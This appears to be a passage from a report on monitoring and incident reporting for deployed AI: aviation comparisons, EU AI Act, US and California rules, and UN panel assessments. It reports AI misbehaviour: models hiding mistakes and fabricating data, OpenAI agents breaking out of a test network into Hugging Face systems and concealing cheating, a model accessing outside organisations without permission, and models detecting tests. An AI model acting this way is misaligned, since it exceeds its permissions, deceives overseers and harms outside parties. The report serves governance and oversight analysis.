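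Sceptics can point to several conditions that support incident reporting in aviation but are missing in AI. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, while a customer who gets a wrong answer often doesn't realise it. Pilots have their own lives at stake and some protection when they report, whereas a company that reports its chatbot's errors may be sued. Pilots report to NASA, which neither sells aircraft nor punishes pilots, and AI has no equivalent body to which companies routinely report in confidence. The experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted said the lack of shared information about incidents was an obstacle to every kind of monitoring. Aircraft also change slowly, so a lesson about one stays useful for years, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

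Aviation also started without legal protection and a neutral recipient for reports. Governments and airlines created both after people had died, and the same could be done for AI. A reporting system can be useful without measuring failure rates. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its own reports can't show how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. AI also has some advantages over aviation, since engineers can often rerun a failed request and a company can withdraw a faulty version everywhere within a day or so.

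Companies have begun to disclose more. In September 2026, OpenAI described six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). This is a useful start, but the company still decides what to publish, and that arrangement failed in 1974.

The reply is convincing about causes and remedies. It is weaker on silent failures, because people can't report what they don't notice, so deployers would still have to check random samples. The shop can adopt the rest of aviation's practice on its own. An employee who stops a wrong refund before payment has seen a near miss, and is more likely to report it if the shop doesn't use such reports to blame whoever approved the last wrong refund.

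## Who must monitor and what the rules require

A report of a near miss helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it. For the refund chatbot, that could be the model's developer, the shop, or the company that supplies the payment tool. Each sees a different part of what happens.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Changes to the model, faults on its servers | Whether a refund was correct |
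| Shop (the deployer) | Order records, complaints, employees' corrections | Changes to the model or its servers |
| Supplier of the payment tool | Every payment and failed call | Why the chatbot made the payment |

Suppose the developer updates the model, and the new version starts treating "final sale" as the name of a discount. The shop gets more complaints about refunds but doesn't know about the update, while the developer sees no errors on its servers. Each company can reasonably assume the other is at fault. Waymo avoids this problem because it both writes its cars' software and runs the cars.

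Customers will take their complaints to the shop no matter who caused the fault. The Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a shop should expect the same. Whether the shop can recover the money from the developer depends mostly on their contract.

### What the contract and the shop's policy should settle

| Matter | Contract with the developer | The shop's own policy |
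|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available until then | No new version pays refunds until staff have retested it |
| Logs | The developer records the model version and any error for each request | Who may read transcripts, and when staff delete them |
| Stopping | The developer reports known faults within a day | One confirmed case of an exposed account switches off account access |
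| Owner | A contact who answers at weekends | A named employee, with a deputy, who may turn off the refund tool |

The 30 days are based on how long retesting takes. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% requires marking about 1,140 conversations, which takes 114 hours, or nearly three weeks' work for one person. Urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, so the contract should allow them with same-day notice.

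A small shop will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. It can still choose a dated version of the model, if the developer offers one, and run its test questions every night in case that version changes anyway. It can also write the right-hand column without anyone's agreement.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main monitoring duties on providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone qualifies for a loan. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do.

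Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system based on a written plan. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, some of it from deployers, throughout the system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Article doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a sample size. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents.

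Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents to national authorities. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

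The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
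| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't yet know the cause can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so the provider should keep an untouched copy of the faulty version.

The European Commission had to give companies guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that autumn and took comments until 7 November. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include wrong classifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. A gradual decline in accuracy could therefore be reportable, but only if it led to one of the four outcomes. The provider doesn't have to report a near miss.

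### The postponed dates

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

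Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, since the postponement doesn't mention them. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027. The two articles therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although no court has ruled on the question.

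Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption fits poorly with the evidence on drift, because the hospital models that Kopanitsa followed became less accurate without anyone changing them, and a similar system could stay exempt while its accuracy fell.

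Under the Omnibus, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must also agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and ways of failing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will presumably put that restriction in their terms, and a hospital that ignored it would have to find the system's weaknesses itself.

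### Duties for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models "with systemic risk", have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The main duty, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". Developers report to the Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

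The Act itself sets no limit in days here, but a voluntary code of practice uses the same limits as Article 73 (2, 10 and 15 days) and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some of the protection that pilots get when they report their own mistakes, although a company could still face a lawsuit over the incident.

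### The United States and China

The United States has no general law on monitoring AI. The closest thing is a set of instructions to federal agencies. Rao and colleagues trace the agencies' continuous monitoring requirements to memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. That would include a chatbot that decides who gets a benefit, but not one that tells people when an office is open.

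Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact systems. They must test each system before use, assess its impact, monitor its performance and any harmful effects, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These duties fall on the deployer, whereas most of the EU's duties fall on the provider.

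Medical devices have older and stricter rules. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would likely cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty, even when they use AI tools designed to let a family doctor do a specialist's test.

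A manufacturer can also get the FDA's approval in advance for changes to its AI, under a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes each intended change, the tests that the new version must pass, and the risks. A version that passes can be released without another application, which removes one reason not to update an ageing model. However, the plan covers only the manufacturer's intended changes, so it doesn't help when a model performs worse because the patients have changed.

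Several states have laws on the most capable models. In 2025 the California Legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four events count:

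- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with later ones in New York and Illinois, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York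 requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

SB 53 barely covers ordinary reliability. A model that gave wrong refunds in shops across California would not cause a critical safety incident as the law defines it. Even the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems doesn't clearly fit any of the four events in that definition, because nobody was hurt and it happened during a test.

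China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A wrong answer that is legal, such as a misstated refund policy, doesn't trigger these duties.

### The chatbot and a medical device under the rules

Suppose the shop opens its chatbot to German customers, and a company sells software in Germany and the United States that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

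| Duty in December 2026 | Refund chatbot | Eye-screening software |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act monitoring plan | No | From August 2028, if the software is covered by then |
| AI Act incident report | No | From August 2028, for breaches of fundamental rights only |
| EU medical device monitoring and incident reports | No | Yes |
| FDA reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions | No | Yes |
| EU notice of a personal data breach | Yes, for most exposed accounts | Yes, for most exposed patient records |
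| California critical incident report | No | No |

The chatbot isn't high-risk, because refunds aren't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It isn't a safety component either, and the Act now explicitly excludes tools used only for customer assistance, convenience or efficiency from that category. The Act still requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, and the shop has to support its staff's understanding of AI. If the chatbot pays the wrong amount to 500 customers, the shop owes them money under ordinary consumer and contract law, but it doesn't have to report the fault to an AI regulator. The shop's strictest deadline comes from EU data protection law. If the chatbot shows a customer someone else's account, the shop has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

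Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, and the eye-screening software misses severe disease in a patient who then loses some sight. In Germany, the software's manufacturer must report this under medical device law, generally within 15 days. From 2028, it will seldom need to send a second report under the EU's AI Act, because Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. In the United States, the manufacturer has 30 days to report. It can adapt the software to the new camera quickly there if its change plan already covers new cameras.

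These rules depend on someone connecting the patient's loss of sight with the software. The patient may see another doctor a year later who never learns that a computer cleared the photograph. Rechecking a random sample of cleared photographs, as Brant and colleagues did in India, would find such cases, but the reporting deadlines don't start until someone knows about one.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

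Companies outside these rules can follow voluntary standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. It calls for monitoring systems in use and planning for user feedback, incidents, changes and retirement. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a company that says it follows the framework may have applied much or little of it.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and independent auditors can certify organisations against it. To meet the standard, an organisation must decide what to monitor, run internal audits, have its managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. The standard also lists controls, including event logs, incident communication and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

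An auditor can check whether the shop has a monitoring plan, whether the alert of 3 March reached the named owner, and what the owner did about it. These checks are useful because many deployers have no such records. But the certificate doesn't cover the failure rate. A shop whose chatbot fails in 5% of conversations could pass if it measures the failures and works on them, and a shop with a 0.1% failure rate could be refused for keeping no records.

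A buyer who wants evidence about the failure rate should ask the auditor to draw 100 conversations at random and mark them again. Suppose the shop claims a rate of 0.4% and the auditor finds three failures. If the claim were true, three or more would turn up less than 1% of the time. Finding no failures would be much weaker evidence, because a chatbot that fails in 2% of conversations still has a 13% chance of getting through 100 without a failure.

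### Compliance so far

As of early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor any of the three states had published a count of the incidents reported under these laws. Developers and the public can report incidents to California confidentially through Cal OES's portal, and the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. Among the systems described here, the main public sources of incident reports are the FDA's database of device reports and the federal crash reports for robotaxis.

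One report under the EU rules is publicly known. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had to report it. The dispute is partly about the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers such incidents.

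The AI Office has nonetheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. It did so after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Anthropic case concerned a model that gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

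The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, which may violate California's AI safety law, SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

Public bodies have also under-reported their AI systems. California's agencies must tell the state's technology department each year which high-risk decision systems they use. In 2025 they reported none. A year later they reported six, including some they had failed to report the first time (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*).

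There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these duties reduces failures. Researchers could test this in the EU, where under the new dates, duties for listed uses, such as hiring, start in December 2027, eight months before those for products. They could compare failure rates in the two groups before and after each date, but only if deployers start measuring them before December 2027.

### Arguments over stricter duties

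The argument for stricter duties is that companies currently decide most of what outsiders learn. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. California has passed two laws on auditing AI, but neither requires developers to have an audit. One creates a voluntary scheme, and the other creates a register of auditors from 2029.

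*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that would go much further. The state would set minimum standards, widen incident reporting, be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law. They mainly address catastrophic harm, so they might do little for a customer who gets the wrong refund, but independent testing of models in use would also help the shops that build on them.

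*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's present approach as a first step. Governments that act early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 responds to both risks by letting developers design their own safeguards while requiring them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The report still recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which may be relevant when weighing its case for trusting developers.

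The argument against such rules is that they cost deployers a lot and may not make anything safer. The EU made a similar argument when it postponed its own rules, saying that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the standards weren't ready. Until they are, a company pays for documents without knowing whether they will be enough. The EU also softened a duty to train staff because of the burden on small firms, and dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans so that providers could adapt the plans to their own organisation. Few monitoring products have been tested in live use, so a general duty to monitor could mainly increase sales of tools that nobody has shown to work. In a small firm, the paperwork would probably also take time from the employee who would otherwise be reading the system's conversations.

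The objection is strong against duties to write plans and assessments, which cost the same whether or not the system works well. It is weaker against a duty to report serious harm, because a deployer whose system causes none has little to report. It is also weak against a duty to publish how much a system is used, because companies already have those figures.

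## How the UN panel and other international assessments judge the evidence

In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI listed gaps in the evidence, including whether AI laws and standards work in practice. Companies and officials will probably quote the panel's first report when they argue about reliability, because governments from every region support the panel's mandate. But the report's section on reliability is short, and few of the sources cited there measure systems in use.

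### Forty experts and a limited mandate

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They come from all five UN regional groups and serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

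The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because doing so would politicise the panel's work. The Assembly also excluded military uses, so the panel can't assess, for example, how reliably a system identifies targets.

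The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The report shows signs of haste in places. For example, section 3.7, "Management, governance and reliability", refers readers to section 2.2 for more on measurement, but that material is in section 2.1, and section 2.2 covers the concentration of AI development. Members broadly agree with the report, though none has to endorse every point.

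### The evidence dilemma

Section 3.7 opens with what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments can make decisions about AI now, with too little evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

This dilemma is mild for common, reversible failures. A shop can measure its chatbot's refund errors within weeks, and it can lift any restriction that proves unnecessary. The dilemma is much harder for rare, severe failures, because people may be harmed during the many thousands of uses it takes to show that such failures are rare.

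Governments also have options between acting and waiting. They could allow a system in a few hospitals if those hospitals check a random sample of its results, which would limit the harm and produce the missing evidence. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to better tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and measurement after release.

### The deployed system as the unit of evaluation

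In section 3.7, the panel says that evaluators must assess the deployed system, including the model, tools, environment and users. This is the section's most important claim for deployers. The panel cites Rabanser and colleagues' study of AI agents, which supports the claim only indirectly because it used simulated customers and connected every model to its tools with the same software. The study didn't compare one model's failure rates across several deployed systems.

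Field studies, such as the one of Google's eye-screening software in Thai clinics, support the claim better. The panel also cites that study, but in a passage about the benefits of eye screening in India that doesn't mention how many images the software rejected in Thailand.

Section 3.7 doesn't discuss the extra work of testing whole systems. If fifty shops build chatbots on the same model, each chatbot is a separate system and needs its own evidence. Tests of the model alone are still useful to all fifty, because they can rule out a bad model with little work before anyone builds on it.

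### Rules that rarely measure their effects

The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, technical standards and companies' voluntary commitments. It finds that these instruments are fragmented and that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools, and others cover only inputs. At the shop, the number of employees who have completed AI training is an input, while the share of wrong refunds they catch is an effect.

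The panel cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of ways to reduce AI risk for the number of instruments, and the AGILE Index, an international index of AI governance, for the claim that effects are rarely measured. But section 3.7 doesn't list the 40 types of instruments or give the number that measure effects, so readers can't check the word "rarely" or find the exceptions, which would be the most useful to copy.

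Later in the report, the panel describes the evidence on whether these instruments work as "thin". They may still work, since a duty to report incidents, for example, might prevent many failures without anyone having measured the change. The panel has said it may publish a separate brief on the subject.

### Human oversight without a number

The UN panel says nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. It cites a legal commentary on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers oversight of high-risk systems. A commentary on one law can't show that no regulator anywhere has set such a requirement, but the gap is easy to recognise, since a company can truthfully say that an employee approves every decision even if the employee reads none of them.

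The shop's test with planted wrong drafts provides such a measure. If employees catch 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. A regulator could set a minimum catch rate in the same way, but the right minimum would depend on how much harm a missed error causes.

The measurement would also need to be repeated. The panel cites a study of whether doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. If the people overseeing a system lose skill over time, the share of errors they caught in its first month will overstate the share they catch a year later.

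### Several agents together

The panel also says that tests of single agents can't detect risks that emerge when several agents interact. It lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as risks of this kind, and cites *Agents of Chaos* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

Suppose a furniture shop has one agent that returns slow-selling sofas to the supplier and another that reorders any item whose stock is low. Each does its job correctly in a test, but together they may send the same sofas back and forth, and the shop pays for delivery every time. Testers could find this fault by running both agents in a copy of the shop's system. Faults involving other companies' agents, such as a customer's shopping assistant, would be harder to find because the shop doesn't know how those agents work or when they change.

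The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but its support for this claim is weak. It cites *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from 2015, which can show that the problem was open then but not how much progress researchers have made since.

### Many benchmark scores, few failure rates

Section 3.7 gives no failure rate for any deployed system, although the report has many figures on capability. For example, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. This imbalance is partly because companies publish few failure rates, but some were available, including those in the Indian eye-screening study that the panel cites.

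Another section reports that studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions with chatbots that people use for mental health. The nearest reference is a news story about a lawsuit. The passage doesn't name the chatbots, define "harmful" or give the operating conditions, so a reader can't tell whether the 9% applies to a popular chatbot today or to a set of deliberately difficult test questions.

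The report gives more detail on how systems fail in less common languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use unless developers have adapted, restricted and tested it for the relevant language and culture.

In Section 2.1, the UN panel recommends continuous measurement of systems after release and lists three possible sources of data: usage patterns from developers, incident reports, and outcomes that users report. Calculating a failure rate from any of these also requires a random sample checked against ground truth, which the panel doesn't list. The panel also notes that there is no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and that developers can't see how people use downloaded models.

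### The International AI Safety Report 2026

World leaders at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a separate series of assessments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second, the *International AI Safety Report*, in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers only general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Like the UN panel, it makes no policy recommendations.

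The assessments class reliability problems as a risk from malfunctions, alongside loss of control and separate from malicious use. This is similar to counting attacks separately from ordinary failures. They also describe performance as "jagged": a system can answer expert science questions but fail to count the objects in a picture. A deployer therefore can't assume that a system that handles hard cases will also handle easy ones.

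Bengio and colleagues judge that leading agents remain too unreliable for many uses. Among other weaknesses, agents have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. They also report fast progress. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is now out of date. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, it would have grown about three- to sixfold between February and December. However, the ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make agents more reliable.

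The two assessments explain the evidence dilemma slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may become stuck with measures that don't work, while the UN panel mentions only that early decisions lack scientific grounding. The first version is more useful to a regulator because it suggests a remedy, such as a rule that expires unless someone shows that it reduces failures.

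### Why their agreement isn't independent confirmation

Both groups find that pre-release tests are becoming less trustworthy, partly because models can now often tell when someone is testing them. They also find that AI agents make oversight harder and that evidence about risks emerges more slowly than new capabilities. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a policy meeting in July saw the two reports as a sign of growing agreement about risks.

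The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups share people and sources. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel cites that report for the evidence dilemma and for its criticism of governance instruments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, also worked on the agent study that the panel cites on evaluating whole systems.

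Some overlap is unavoidable because few people study these questions, though most of the contributors to the two reports are different. The shared claims may well be right, but a company or official who cites both reports for the same point should count them as roughly one source and look up the original study.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is another international assessment, issued by the Singapore government's AI Safety Institute. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Four concern operation and monitoring, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. Another, on testing and deployment, concerns the stability of systems with several agents. These headings are closer to a deployer's daily work than the UN panel's, but nobody can check a principle such as "human oversight" until a number is attached to it.

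### The September brief

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first single-topic brief, on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. In its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel describes agents that got around network restrictions and tried to hide that they had cheated, without a person directing the individual steps. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

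The incident happened while OpenAI was training and testing the agents, not in a customer product. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that it happened "in a real system, not a laboratory", which is true of the live systems the agents broke into. But the incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate for deployed agents, because the tasks, permissions and safeguards in a cybersecurity test differ from those in a product. It does show that a company should include its test environments when it lists ways its systems can harm others.

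In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu calls for "system-level assurance, covering both the AI itself and the system around it". Assurance here means evidence that the protections work. The brief itself only reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options. Lu's call extends the argument of section 3.7 from evaluation to safeguards. For the refund chatbot, this would mean testing the account lock, the payment limit and the employee on call as well as the model's answers.

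### Criticism of the panel

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a company's poor testing and oversight as a mysterious problem inside the model. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result and not a system failure. They would rather hold companies legally liable than look for technical fixes.

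The panel's own documents partly address this. In its press release, the panel names overlooked "basic cybersecurity practices" as the immediate lesson of the incident. The brief also notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues quote this note but argue that the brief doesn't follow it, for example when it describes agents as willingly taking a risk for the benefit of the group.

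Defining failure settles some of the dispute without a theory of what happens inside a model. If OpenAI required its agents to stay inside the test network, they failed when they left it, whatever the cause. The company is still responsible for the weak barrier, just as Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot. The two sides then disagree mainly about the remedy.

Courts can apply liability now, and it gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief discusses liability but raises difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and covering losses too large for one firm. Liability does little about silent failures, so it works best alongside monitoring. Monitoring records could also help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care.

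Tucker, Dignum and three others had already argued in July that the preliminary report doesn't establish the panel's independence. The panel's safeguards are mostly procedural. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The report also names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. These measures offer some protection against direct pressure but less against conflicts of interest, because the report lists each member's country but not their employer. The panel could easily add employers and financial interests to the list.

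### What governments did with the report

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries.

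When the report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took a side on the evidence dilemma by telling governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The panel made no such recommendation because its mandate doesn't allow it to tell governments what to do.

Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the theme of management, governance and reliability. According to Wang and Chen (2026) in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, he spoke mainly about developing countries' lack of capacity to evaluate AI, audit its security and set standards, and about China's efforts to help. Wang and Chen write for China's state news agency, which has a reason to emphasise that part of his talk. Still, capacity matters for reliability, because a health ministry that can't test a foreign system has to rely on the seller's figures.

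Access and capacity were also the themes on which governments agreed most. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in consultations before the meeting, while most other groups ranked safety first. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline, and the United States emphasised adoption and economic growth. EJIL: Talk! found that states were divided on human rights and said little about a forum to address risks to peace and security. CADE's list of recurring themes from the official summary includes capacity, human rights and child protection, but not the measurement of failures in deployed systems.

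Separately from the international assessments, the EU finished postponing its rules for high-risk systems that summer. In June the US president had signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. That access doesn't help anyone learn how the models perform after release.

The clearest demand for better evidence came from outside the UN, at a 23 July meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which brings together officials and experts. Tanner and colleagues report that participants generally agreed on the need for more data from real deployments and for independent evaluators besides the government safety institutes, though participants also acknowledged obstacles to collecting such data. The meeting's rules keep speakers anonymous, so nobody can hold a government or company to what its representative said.

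The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any dialogues after that one, although the panel's mandate runs for three years.
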